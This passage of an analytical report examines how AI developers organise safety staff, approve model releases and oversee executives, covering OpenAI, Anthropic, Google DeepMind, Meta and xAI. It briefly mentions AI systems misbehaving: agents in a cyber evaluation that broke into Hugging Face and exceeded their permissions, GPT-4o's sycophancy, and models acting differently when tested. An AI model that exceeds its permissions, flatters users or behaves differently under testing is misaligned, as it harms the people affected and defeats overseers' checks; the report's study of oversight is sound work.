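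NASA had therefore left the decision with its chief executive, but had made sure that he heard the objection in full from people whose budgets did not depend on the launch, and that he had to overrule it under his own name. That is a large improvement on the Challenger call. AI developers would find it hard to copy in one respect, because a technical authority gets much of its power from control over waivers, and engineers can only refuse to waive a requirement that is written down precisely. Safety frameworks contain some such requirements, but none as firm as a temperature limit for a seal.

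### Three lines, banks and the EU Code

Many large companies use the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes, to separate the people who take risks from those who check them. The first line is the operations staff, who build and sell the product and so are responsible for its risks. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who set the rules and advise and challenge the first line. The third line, internal audit, examines whether the first two are working and reports to the board. Under the auditors' professional standards, the board approves the chief auditor's appointment, pay, budget and removal.

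Jonas Schuett applied this model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). Researchers and product developers would form the first line, and the second would include a risk team and the lawyers. He argued that the model could expose risks that everyone assumes someone else is handling. In his later paper on internal audit, he proposed that auditors give the board its own source of information about the company's risk management and be a contact for whistleblowers.

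For example, if a developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, the training team runs the tests, and the risk team chooses them and disputes results that look too good. The auditor checks, without repeating the tests, that the training team ran them on the model the company released and gave them the planned time, and that the figure in the board's papers matches the log.

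Schuett acknowledged little evidence that the three lines model reduces risk. Banks used versions of it before the 2008 financial crisis. In a 2015 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto blamed the model's failures on badly aligned incentives in the first line, a second line without enough independence or skill, and poor risk assessment by the auditors. AI developers could easily repeat all of these. An auditor can also certify that a company followed an inadequate procedure. An audit confirming that OpenAI had run all its planned tests on the GPT-4o update would have missed the sycophancy, unless the auditor had asked why nobody had planned a test for it.

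After the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators gave more importance to the chief risk officer, who heads the second line. In 2015, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, published principles that call for this officer to have direct access to the board or its risk committee and not to run a business line as well. Under these principles, directors can meet the officer without other executives present, the board approves the officer's appointment and dismissal, and the bank explains any dismissal to its supervisor. European data protection officers similarly report directly to the highest level of management.

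Some evidence suggests that the reporting line matters. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better returns in 2007 and 2008 than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive. But boards that already cared about risk may have been more likely to choose this arrangement, so the reporting line may explain only part of the difference. The reporting line also matters only if someone holds the post. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for much of the previous year.

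The European Union has borrowed from both traditions. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories allocate four responsibilities:

- owning the risks, which can fall to executives such as the heads of research and product;
- supporting and monitoring risk management, for instance under a chief risk officer;
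- assuring the board that the risk management is adequate, for instance through internal audit;
- overseeing the whole, for instance through a board committee.

In the chapter's model allocation of responsibilities, the executive responsible for support and monitoring must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business that may create the risk. Companies may allocate the responsibilities differently if they can justify it. The chapter also requires adequate staff, money, computing power and access to information for these roles. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

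### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has changed its arrangements for safety staff more often and more publicly than its competitors. In 2023 it set up Superalignment, a team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of its computing power to the work. Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and distributed its work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised computing power.

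OpenAI's Superalignment team was about as separate as a team at a developer gets, and one of its leaders was among the most senior people in the company, but it still seems to have lost the competition for chips. Salib saw its end as a sign that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. He argued that Leike and Sutskever had no need to exaggerate, because they could easily have had equally prestigious jobs making models more capable. This is a fair answer to the charge that they were defending an obsolete department, but it does not rule out an ordinary dispute over resources, in which managers thought the work was worthwhile but deserved less than a fifth of the company's chips.

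By August 2024, according to Kokotajlo, only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI remained at OpenAI. He attributed this to people "individually giving up". That October, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for such systems. Fortune (2024) reports that the team's economic research went to OpenAI's chief economist and that Brundage did not say how the company was redeploying the other staff.

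OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, created in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission, lasted until February 2026. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and then resigned in July, according to Gizmodo.

The July 2026 reorganisation affected far more people. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) describe it, the latter citing a report in *Wired*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose role was expanded to vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. Neither article shows that Heidecke left because of the merger.

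In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this in a statement to ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026), saying it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety." Constantin (2026) added the denial to *OpenAI preparedness team*, an article based on the newspaper's report, and admitted that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

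The two accounts are closer than they sound. In both, senior staff handle the risks by subject. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, stayed to work on self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. The dispute is mostly about whether people who work in different teams but report to the same boss still count as one team.

Constantin wrote that no single team now had the whole picture. According to OpenAI, Jain has it, but she also runs the rest of safety. Some dangers also span more than one subject. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could break into computers and tended to exceed their permissions. A cyber specialist might have found the first trait tolerable, and an autonomy specialist the second. A warning from a subject lead now has to go through Jain and Glaese, and presumably Chen, before it reaches Altman,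 unless it goes through the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks and advises management.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) relays a *Wired* report of a "messy reorganization" of the alignment teams that summer and lists several more departures, including Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Tom's Guide warns against assuming that these departures shared a cause. Still, constant changes of management can weaken a reporting line, even if every new version of it is sensible. A new head of safety needs time to learn which warnings to trust, and staff need time to learn whether they can rely on that person.

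Aleksander Madry, who led Preparedness until mid-2024 and left OpenAI in May 2026, announced in October that he was returning because safety had to become a central priority. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that he will work with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on how fast the technology should advance and what that means for strategy. This gives a safety specialist a much more direct route to top management than the subject leads have, though his route, like theirs, goes through the research leadership.

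### The other developers

Less is public about other companies, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees its safety framework. In October 2024 it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He has the standing to be heard and understands the models, but he also helps build them, a combination of roles that the Basel principles tell banks to avoid. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities, was part of the policy division when Fortune described it in 2025. This gave its members some distance from the people who trained the models.

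Google DeepMind has specialist safety teams inside the organisation that builds its Gemini models. It has also described two internal councils above those teams, one for responsibility and safety in general and one for the risks of very advanced AI, led by co-founder Shane Legg. Such councils can bring a concern to senior people quickly, but the members of these two are mostly the company's own executives and scientists, so the councils resemble a well-informed second line of defence more than an independent third line.

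Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. The company said this would help it scale the work, an argument similar to OpenAI's. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 proposed naming an owner for each kind of risk, such as cyberattacks. Naming an owner would make clear who is responsible for a risk, but not whether that person also has to ship the model.

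None of these documents shows who sets the pay of the people who run the tests or who can dismiss them. Outsiders can compare the companies' titles and committees fairly easily but know almost nothing about their functional reporting lines.

### Should safety staff work for the builders?

OpenAI defends embedding safety staff mainly by pointing to timing. Chen wrote in his memo that the company was training models at a much faster pace and that release cycles had shortened, which made safety harder to coordinate than ever. In a statement to *Wired*, he said integration would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

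There is a serious argument for embedding safety staff in the teams that build models. By the time a finished model reaches a separate safety team, its training data and rewards are fixed, so that team can only add filters or recommend a delay. An embedded researcher could have questioned OpenAI's plan to reward GPT-4o for users' approval before training with that reward began. Embedded staff also hear things that nobody writes in a report, such as which test result worried the builders.

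Elon Musk has said that at xAI safety is everyone's job. The best argument for this view is that a safety department can lead everyone else to stop thinking about safety, and can reassure outsiders while having no power. Shared responsibility works in Toyota's factories, where any worker can signal a fault and the line stops if nobody fixes it quickly. But Toyota gives each worker a definite power, and a badly fitted door is easy to see. A researcher at an AI developer who suspects that a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested has no such power, and the fault is harder to see. If everyone is responsible for finding the evidence, each person can reasonably assume that a colleague is doing it.

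The case for separate safety staff is that people check their own work badly. Even an honest researcher who spent four months designing a safeguard is the wrong person to certify that it works, because they will look first for the failures they designed it to prevent. Embedded staff also share a deadline and a boss with the team whose work they check. Lund, who was embedded in this sense, knew the engineering as well as anyone with a vote, but he gave way when his superior reminded him that he was also a manager.

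Chen also takes the pace of new models as given. If models arrive faster than a separate team can examine them, a company can move the examiners closer to the builders, or it can slow down. Glaese is now responsible for research as well as safety, so anyone who thinks the pace is dangerous has to say so to someone who also has to keep research moving. She may well listen, since she comes from alignment work, but under this structure whether she does depends on her character.

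David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and, in an essay in *The Atlantic*, accused the company of rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He blamed its culture, in which safety "starts with unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

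Robinson did not blame the reporting lines, so critics of the July merger should be careful about citing him in support. If he is right about the culture, changing whom the safety teams report to would change little. He felt that he should have stayed to fight for change but that the company's speed made this next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. But one of his recommendations does bear on structure. He wants developers to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, which rely on redundancy so that no single mistake leads to disaster. A second team that can reach a different answer is a form of redundancy, but a poor one if it has the same boss and deadline as the first.

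The strongest evidence for OpenAI's side is that it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after the merger. A result from staff who reported through the research organisation had evidently stopped a flagship launch, so embedded safety staff can still prevent a release. But embedding is more likely to fail when the evidence is ambiguous and few people are watching, neither of which was true of Astra.

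### Embedding some staff and separating others

A company can combine the two arrangements. Some safety staff could work with the builders, shape the training and report to the head of research. A smaller group could take no part in building the model, choose its own tests and report to someone who is not responsible for launches. NASA's technical authorities and the EU Code both lead to roughly this division. It answers most of both objections, because the embedded staff still find things out early and nobody has to certify a safeguard they built.

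Splitting safety staff between an embedded group that builds safeguards and a separate group that inspects them has drawbacks. Few people can evaluate the most advanced models well, and many of them would rather build safeguards than inspect other people's. The separate group also depends on the embedded staff to tell it where to look, so it will miss things if they see it as policing them. NASA's practice of keeping its technical authorities at the same centres as the projects, but funding them separately, is a sensible compromise. Even then, both groups usually report ultimately to the chief executive, so the separate group needs a functional reporting line to the board for doubts about decisions the chief executive has already made.

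Developers have begun to get some of this assurance from outside. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also promises external auditors. In October, Anthropic announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, though employees should not share details of model architectures with them. OpenAI said that it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. These evaluators do not depend on the developer for promotion, but the company still has some hold over them because it decides whether to let them back in.

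Outside evaluators also depend on employees. Korbak and colleagues wrote that safety staff rely on close collaboration with outside experts to decide how to handle the risks they find, and Korbak himself had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Even an evaluator with access to the company needs an employee who knows which logs matter and feels safe pointing them out. The company can also limit what the evaluator publishes. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the pilot findings that METR could share.

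## Who has the final say on releasing a model

Employee-like access lets METR's staff study an Anthropic model closely but does not give them a vote on its release. Most safety staff at AI developers are in the same position. Whether they can stop a launch by objecting depends on what power they, or a body that listens to them, have over the decision.

### Advice, sign-off, veto and reversal

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Thursday. On Monday a safety reviewer asks for the logs of one worrying test, and by Wednesday night nobody has sent them. What happens next depends on the reviewer's power:

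- A reviewer who can only recommend may advise a delay, but the executive in charge can launch anyway, and the missing logs make the advice easier to dismiss.
- If the release needs the reviewer's sign-off, the model waits, and the executive suddenly has a reason to find the logs.
- A reviewer with a veto has to object on incomplete evidence or let the model go out.
- A reviewer who can reverse decisions may get the model withdrawn later, after customers have built products on it and attackers have tried it. If the company has published the weights, nobody can withdraw them.

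A reviewer's silence stops a release only when the release needs the reviewer's sign-off. Under a veto, the release goes ahead unless the reviewer objects, so an executive can defeat the veto by giving the reviewer information late. A required sign-off lets one overworked reviewer hold up a harmless model for weeks. A company can fix that by setting a deadline after which silence counts as consent, but this turns the sign-off into a veto.

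### GPT-6 Astra's path through OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The published version dates from April 2025. OpenAI was preparing another in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but Stokel-Walker was still describing the same decision process in mid-November. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example, although its path through that process is only partly public.

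OpenAI's staff first test the model and compare the results with two thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In early August, tests over a few days showed a jump in Astra's hacking ability. On the night of 6 August, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

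Evaluators can lose the argument at this stage if someone decides that a result, or a whole model, falls outside the usual procedure. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, according to Obsolete, an AI industry newsletter. That description may have been fair, but when a manager makes a similar decision about a single test, the evaluators may be the only other people who know.

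The results then go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI's leadership appoints staff to the group for one-year terms. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. Obsolete reported in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal chaired it and that OpenAI's new framework did not name the other members. Outsiders won't know if the chair sends up a recommendation that half the group opposes.

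Altman, or someone he designates, makes the final management decision and "can approve or reject" the group's advice. The framework also lets leadership decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot delay a launch by withholding its opinion. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, written in November 2026, says that risk determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. This wording could mean that minor updates don't need a full review, but it could also let executives choose which models the group sees.

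If Altman rejected the group's advice, its members would find out. Other employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except where the information is too sensitive, and could then compare the advice with what the company did. This may be difficult in practice. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures had been "very siloed", and that it was never clear what the company had promised or who was working on it.

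Breaking the Preparedness Framework may also have few legal consequences. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it complies with Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. But according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by campaigners who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, California can penalise the company for breaking the newer document, which leaves out the SAG's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. If the campaigners have read the documents correctly, an executive who bypassed the SAG would break company policy but perhaps no enforceable rule.

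### The committee that can halt a release

The last stage is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the only body in the chain with members from outside management. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, its members included Altman and several other executives. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent board committee (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024), and Altman left. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The Decoder listed the other members as Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

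The committee got firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object in return for conditions that OpenAI accepted. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the committee require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Executives therefore cannot answer the committee's objections just by showing that a model passed its tests.

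When deciding safety and security matters, the company's directors must also consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the ordinary balancing rule for public benefit corporations. Fortune (2025) described putting safety before money as the core of the commitments. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.

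OpenAI has described the committee's power in slightly different ways. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee oversees management's decisions and the board can reverse them, possibly after a launch. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved, which is a veto. The California memorandum gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which sounds more like a required sign-off. If the committee asked for data and got no reply, the approval right would delay the release, while the veto would do so only if the committee acted in time.

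The contract that sets out the approval right would settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it. According to Not For Private Gain, the company also has not explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. If executives decide which matters qualify, they can bypass the committee without overruling Kolter, and he may never hear of the decision.

Kolter, the chair, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives all the information that board gets, including anything extra on safety. He cannot sit on the company's board, so he has no duty to make its business succeed. But executives decide what to tell the board, and Kolter's right to the same information does not help if they leave out a bad result.

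The memorandum also required that, within a year, at least one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the same condition. In September 2026, a few weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who led its alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated models for the US government. Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that he had joined both boards. The OpenAI Foundation's account is more likely to be right. The foundation announced that he would be a director of the nonprofit, a member of the committee and only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

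Christiano gives the committee a second member who can read an evaluation report critically. He has argued for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so a company that wanted a docile committee would be unlikely to choose him. He is also a government adviser, and in that role he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

The committee's lack of time and staff is a bigger problem. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are all part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The memorandum entitles the nonprofit to use the company's staff and resources for free, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what it reasonably needs,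 so the committee could probably get help if it asked. But any evaluators OpenAI lent it would still depend on the company for promotion.

Most of the nonprofit's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." These directors could in principle weaken the committee. They would have to notify California's attorney general before materially changing its authority, but the memorandum mentions no such requirement for replacing a member. If OpenAI broke the agreement, the attorney general could take the company to court in San Francisco. A safety researcher who saw the company bypass the committee probably couldn't, because the researcher is not a party to the agreement.

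### What the committee has done with its power

The best evidence of the committee's work is Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial on 12 May 2026, which Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee asked for more data before its final review, which delayed the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

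The testimony is sworn evidence that the committee has used its power and that management complied. The committee's requests for data delayed releases, which suggests that its approval works as a sign-off in practice. But the quoted testimony gives no names, dates or lengths, so a delay could have been two days for a missing chart or two months for a new safeguard. Executives may have complied because they respect the committee, or because it has not yet asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

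Astra should have been a harder case. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance when given the right tools. OpenAI had intended to extend the Preparedness Framework before any model became this dangerous. According to Not For Private Gain, the company gave Astra the Critical label before extending the framework and while it was still working out safeguards. If the committee followed its usual practice, it would have had to judge those safeguards without a written standard.

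OpenAI released Astra but at first limited its most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers, as planned in an update it published before the launch. The committee evidently did not block the release permanently. It is not publicly known whether the committee demanded the restriction or only approved what management proposed. Kolter's two formal delays cannot have included Astra's launch, because he testified about them in May.

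It is also unclear who decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Her explanation presents the decision as management's. But an effective committee might leave little evidence of its influence, because executives who expect it to refuse a release would withdraw the model before asking.

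The break-in at Hugging Face is a more worrying case for the committee because it arose from testing, not a release. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. The committee's remit covers model development as well as deployment, so it could have intervened. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee the investigation, but a committee that meets to review launches may be poorly placed to stop an experiment already running.

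### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

Anthropic's decision to release a model starts with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the October 2024 version of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the two decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The officer's duties included approving deployments, so on paper a release required the officer's sign-off. The policy did not specify what would happen if the two disagreed.

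If they decided to release the model, they first had to share their decision, the test report and the feedback from staff with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Evaluators whose advice they rejected could therefore expect somebody above Amodei to see it. However, the board and the Trust were only notified, and the release did not have to wait for their reply.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published risk reports and safety roadmaps. It also gave up a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. This probably weakens the officer's position, because a refusal is easier to defend when a written rule requires it. The company had reasons for the change, since a pause by one developer may let a less careful one take the lead, but a chief executive can use that argument against almost any individual objection.

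The prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, director of a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board. The board could still intervene under its general authority or dismiss Amodei, but safety staff cannot count on a board vote.

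The Trust is one step further from the decision. It has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and it can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. To stop a release that the other directors supported, the trustees would have to learn of the danger, persuade their four appointees to act or replace them, and rely on the board to overrule Amodei. A determined Trust might do this over several months, but it could hardly do so in the week before a launch.

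The Trust's majority is also narrow, at four of the seven directors. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose the other three. If those three favour a release and one Trust appointee joins them, the board approves it four to three. The Trust's appointees may well have good reasons to disagree, and they would not be exercising much independent judgement if they always voted together.

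The founders influence releases mostly by running the company, since Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, are both founders. Their 50.1% of the votes does not give them a formal say over releases. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Frazier called the structure "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders' role could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The trustees now choose their own successors, so the founders' influence over them should fade.

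When Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. If the rules count votes in the same way, the founders' votes could now block outside investors from doing this. The Trust would then depend mainly on the founders for protection, though they are also the people it would most likely have to restrain.

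### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

AI developers' safety frameworks are more alike than the companies themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability as a shared feature of these frameworks. This means some internal or external oversight of whether the company follows its policy. This table draws on frameworks that the companies published in 2025, and later practice may differ.

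| Developer | Who approves a release | Can anyone outside management stop it? | Who controls the shareholder votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils review the safety case for a model that nears a danger threshold. Whether the chief executive can overrule them is undisclosed. | Undisclosed | Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes in Alphabet, the parent company. |
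| Meta | A leadership team approves the model, asks for more tests or demands more safeguards. Its members are undisclosed. | Undisclosed | Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority. |
| xAI | Undisclosed. The framework provides for an owner for each kind of risk. | Undisclosed | Elon Musk has control. |

Google DeepMind appears to require sign-off from its councils, which would be stronger than the SAG's power to recommend. But the councils are mostly insiders, so management keeps the power. At Meta and xAI, a board committee that blocked a model would be defying Zuckerberg or Musk, who can replace the board. Each might accept the committee's decision, as Altman has apparently accepted Kolter's, but the committee would know that it depended on his goodwill.

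### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It fits on one page and is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers:

- controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or gaining access they should not have;
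- an internal team that makes sure the controls and monitoring work, and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor who assesses whether they work;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the effort and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The companies promise to "empower an internal team", but the accord does not define the team's powers. They could include the authority to shut down a training run, or only a budget and a mandate to write reports. Each company also decides who the team reports to and who can dismiss its head. A team that fixes problems as well as checking for them will have to check its own fixes.

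The term "independent committee" is just as loose. It could mean that the members are not employees, that they do no business with the company, or that its controlling shareholder cannot remove them. In the California memorandum, OpenAI agreed that independent directors must not be employees or managers and must have no relationship that could compromise their judgement, but its board decides who qualifies. Two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are substantial customers of OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain. Under a loose definition they could sit on an independent committee, and they might do it well, but their companies depend on the products the committee would be delaying.

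The accord's committee oversees and receives reports but has no power to refuse a release. OpenAI's SSC already has more authority. The accord could still be an improvement for a developer without a safety committee, because a written report to directors makes it harder for a chief executive to claim later that nobody had warned them. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could supply the missing definitions, although Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The accord leaves open whether its commitments should become law "over time".

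### When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit board controlled all of OpenAI, and investors had no vote. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors (D'Angelo, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) used their strongest formal power and dismissed Altman, the chief executive. They could not make the dismissal last a week, although their legal right to remove him was never the main problem.

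The directors gave the public almost no explanation for dismissing Altman beyond their complaint about his candour. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard the news only minutes before everyone else. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned in protest. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. As Stokel-Walker recounts, Altman returned four days after his dismissal and most of the directors who had removed him left, though D'Angelo stayed.

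OpenAI's directors could replace the chief executive, but much of the company's value lay in employees who were free to leave and whom the board couldn't replace. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. The employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many no doubt also liked Altman or thought the board had behaved badly.

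Secrecy made this worse. Toner later said that the directors had told almost nobody in advance because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them. She was probably right, but the secrecy left the directors without a successor the staff would accept or a documented case to show the staff. Employees had to choose between Altman, whom they knew, and four directors who would not explain themselves. Even Murati, whom the directors had chosen as interim chief executive, wanted Altman back.

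The crisis is an imperfect test of safety oversight because the directors were not trying to stop a particular model. Toner later said that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, but the independent review did not find that safety concerns had prompted the dismissal. A board that halted a release over a clear test result might have had more support, especially from the safety staff.

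The SSC's narrower power removes one cause of the directors' defeat in 2023. Executives and employees can accept a six-week delay without taking sides over who runs the company, so the committee can use its power more than once. Kolter has described delays that met no resistance, which fits this. His access to the company board's papers should also help him document an objection, which the 2023 directors failed to do. If executives ignored a formal halt, California's attorney general could back him in court.

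OpenAI's employees can still leave, and they still have financial reasons to support a popular chief executive. Microsoft kept a stake of about 27% in OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, along with rights to its technology until 2032. OpenAI is also reportedly planning its own share offering, in 2027 or sooner. A board that dismissed Altman just before the offering would threaten far more employee wealth than the directors did in 2023. Once the shares were trading, employees could sell some and depend less on a single deal, but they would see a boardroom fight affect the share price within minutes.

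Anthropic's trustees would face a similar problem if they ever used their directors to remove Amodei. The trustees have more control over the board than the company's investors do, and the founders cannot use their 50.1% of the votes to remove the Trust's four appointees. But the founders lead much of the company's research, and several of them left OpenAI together in 2020 and 2021 to start Anthropic. If they left again, many employees would presumably follow them.

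## What a lawyer's professional duties protect, and what they leave out

An in-house lawyer's client is the company, and most of the lawyer's other professional duties depend on that. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, most employees took his side. Lawyers in the legal department may have felt the same loyalty, but they could not treat Altman as their client.

### The client is the company

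State courts license American lawyers and can suspend or disbar them. Most states base their rules of conduct on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Under *Rule 1.13* (2023), a lawyer employed by a company "represents the organization acting through its duly authorized constituents". Constituents include directors, officers, employees and shareholders. The chief executive is one of them and normally instructs the lawyer on the company's behalf. If his interests and the company's conflict, the lawyer must make clear to him that the company is the client. Under the official comments to the Model Rules, reprinted in ACC's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024), the lawyer should also tell him that he may want his own lawyer.

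If the chief executive tells the general counsel to drop a matter, the general counsel can reply that the matter belongs to the company and that the board may need to hear about it.

Model Rule 2.1 requires lawyers to exercise independent professional judgement and give candid advice, even when the client will dislike it. The advice can cover moral and social considerations as well as law, so a general counsel may tell the chief executive that a release would be legal but wrong. But the chief executive can ignore this advice. Under a comment in the State Bar of California's *Chapter 1. Lawyer-Client Relationship*, lawyers ordinarily have to accept the company's decisions on policy and operations, "including ones entailing serious risk". The same is true under the Model Rules. A lawyer therefore has a professional duty to reach an honest conclusion about a dangerous model, but no authority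 over its release.

### When a lawyer must go over an executive's head

Rule 1.13 requires a lawyer to take a matter to a higher authority in the company only if several conditions are all met. Lawyers call this reporting up.

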